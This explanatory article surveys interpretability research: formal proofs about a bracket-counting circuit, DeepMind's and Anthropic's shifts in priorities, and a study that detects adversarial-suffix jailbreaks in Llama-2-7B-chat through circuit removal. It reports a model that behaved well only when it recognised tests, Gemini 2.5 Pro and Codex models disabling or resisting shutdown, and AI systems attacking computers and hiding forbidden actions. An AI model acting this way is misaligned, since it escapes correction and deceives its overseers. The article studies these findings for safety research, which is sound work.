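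Cammarata is much more optimistic, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from image models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early subject of circuit research, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

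### Proofs about small parts of a model

A related view treats interpretability as debugging. Researchers should be able to find the mechanism behind a fault, change it with predictable effects, and prove that the change works on every input in a precisely defined set. Testing a sample of inputs can't prove this, so supporters want to use formal methods, which can prove statements about the whole set.

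The bracket-counting circuit gives an idea of what such a proof could look like. Suppose, using the same invented threshold as before, that the model closes a list with `]]` when b/n is above 0.07, where b is the number of opening brackets so far and n is the number of tokens. Consider every text with one opening bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The rule is right when

1/n < 0.07 for flat lists, so n must be at least 15

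2/n > 0.07 for nested lists, so n can be at most 28

It is therefore correct on every such text of 15 to 28 tokens, whatever the other tokens are. No one could test all these texts one by one.

This proof is about the rule, and a proof about the network would also have to show that the network follows the rule on all these texts, despite the influence of everything outside the circuit. Verification programs can reason exhaustively about small networks made of simple steps, but standard attention is hard for them. Supporters therefore suggest redesigning attention to make proofs easier. They don't expect anyone to prove that a model will never produce harmful output. They also don't need a circuit to be the only one that fits, as long as the proof would expose any other route to the same behaviour on the chosen inputs.

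### Google DeepMind's reasons for changing course

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why the DeepMind team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They think the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding still seems far away. In their view, a network has some legible structure that drives its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect its performance. Researchers have made progress in understanding the legible structure but very little in understanding the messy rules.

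They also regret spending much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and judging them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. They couldn't tell from better scores whether the features were useful. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

The team now gives each project a proxy task, a measurable problem on current models that stands in for the real goal. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They did this without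 extracting a circuit, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple direction.

Sometimes researchers don't need the model's internals at all. In one DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and would shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally when other researchers gave them the same clarification.)

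Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind still support work on circuits. They say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained transcoders, and that reverse-engineering should remain one approach among many. A proxy task can also test understanding directly, if researchers predict the effect of an intervention and then try it. But the DeepMind team holds work on tiny models such as GPT-2 Small to a higher standard, because its results may not carry over to frontier models. Much of the best evidence about circuits comes from models of that size.

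*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach will crowd out understanding. It argues that interpretability methods need more resources than the methods they compete with, which ignore the model's internals, so only research that scores best on the chosen metric survives. Nanda and colleagues accept that curiosity-driven research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, but they think too many interpretability researchers already prefer it.

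Basic research has sometimes had practical benefits that nobody was aiming for. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. In that case, it helped to know what one kind of head does, which is more than knowing where it is but far less than having a full account of a model.

### Anthropic's reasons

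*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to split models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Models may increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This complicates DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Reading the chain of thought solved the shutdown puzzle in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would help less with a model that hadn't written down what confused it. Researchers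 would then have to look at the activations, though not necessarily at a circuit.

Lindsey's other main reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its context influenced the decision. Such questions can be hard to settle. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause when it assessed recent cybersecurity incidents, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models. It suspects that changes to the training environments are responsible. Testing this explanation about training doesn't require a circuit.

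Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, and it kept publishing work on circuits in the year its priorities changed. The study of interference weights by Turner and colleagues appeared in August 2026. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a study of how a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to change a behaviour could use these connections to choose features instead of trying them all.

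### A jailbreak circuit that nobody explained

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) extracted a circuit for this behaviour from Llama-2-7B-chat and used it without working out what its parts do. Each prompt contained a harmful request followed by a suffix of odd-looking text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model comply. The model's answers began with words such as "Sure, here is a plan".

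The researchers used 100 prompts to search for the circuit. Edge attribution patching did badly when it kept fewer than 10% of the edges, so they used subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the edges much as Edge Pruning does. The circuit contains 5% of the graph's 1,592,881 edges, or about 80,000, which is too many for anyone to read one by one.

To test it, they set the circuit's edges to zero while the model produced the first token of its answer, then restored the edges and let the model finish. As a baseline, they gave the model a random first token instead. The table shows how often the model refused.

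| Source of the first token | Hacking and stealing prompts | Broader set of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| Model without the circuit trained on one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| Model without the circuit trained on three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

The best result is a large improvement on the baseline. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack, the success rate was 20%, compared with 70% for a random first token. The weakest result means little, because a difference of 8 percentage points is only four of the 50 test prompts.

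The paper reports refusal rates, although it presents this as a way to detect jailbreaks. A detector could compare the model's answers with and without the circuit, and flag a prompt if the model complies with the circuit but refuses without it. Judging such a detector would require knowing how often it flags harmless prompts. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test this, or measure how much removing the circuit harmed other tasks. They noticed that the model without the circuit often repeated tokens and almost always started its answers in the same way. When they left the circuit out for the whole answer, the output was nonsense.

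The circuit might respond specifically to jailbreaks, or it might start any agreeable answer with "Sure", and either would explain the table. In the second case, removing the circuit could make the model refuse a request for a bread recipe, and a developer could get much the same effect by forcing every answer to start with "I cannot". Mehrbod and colleagues found that the most important nodes attend to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. They think this supports the idea that safety training and the attacker's instructions compete inside the model, but a node that starts agreeable answers could also attend to all three.

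Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running harmless prompts through the same procedure, without describing any individual edge. This use doesn't need a full characterisation, because developers need to measure how many attacks the method stops and how many ordinary requests it spoils, and they can measure both from the output.

### Claims that depend on what the parts do

Output measurements are less useful for attacks that nobody has tried yet. The refusal rates don't show whether removing the circuit would stop a jailbreak that uses role-play and has no suffix. After the removal, this attack should still work if the circuit's role is to detect suffixes, but it should fail if the circuit's role is to start agreeable answers. Researchers who know the role can therefore predict the result before anyone has seen the attack, as Gao and colleagues predicted two failures of the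 bracket-counting circuit. Their description left out some of the circuit's parts, so even predictions about new inputs don't always need a complete account.

Explaining why an intervention works can also depend on knowing the role of what it changes. Subtracting the test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have revealed misaligned behaviour that the model was hiding. It could also have caused the behaviour, if the direction contained something related to misalignment as well as awareness of tests. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers should check for it. One check would be to subtract the direction when the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misaligned behaviour became more common there too, the 8% would be a poor estimate of what the model does when it thinks nobody is testing it. To settle this, researchers need to characterise only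 that direction, not the whole model.

Showing that a mechanism is absent requires a much fuller characterisation. Finding one circuit for honest answers and describing it correctly doesn't show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, because a different circuit might take over on other prompts. Monitoring isn't enough either. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model explicitly thinks about lying, which could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Ruling out deception on every input would take either the complete understanding that the ambitious side hopes for or a proof that covers the whole model, and neither exists for any frontier model.
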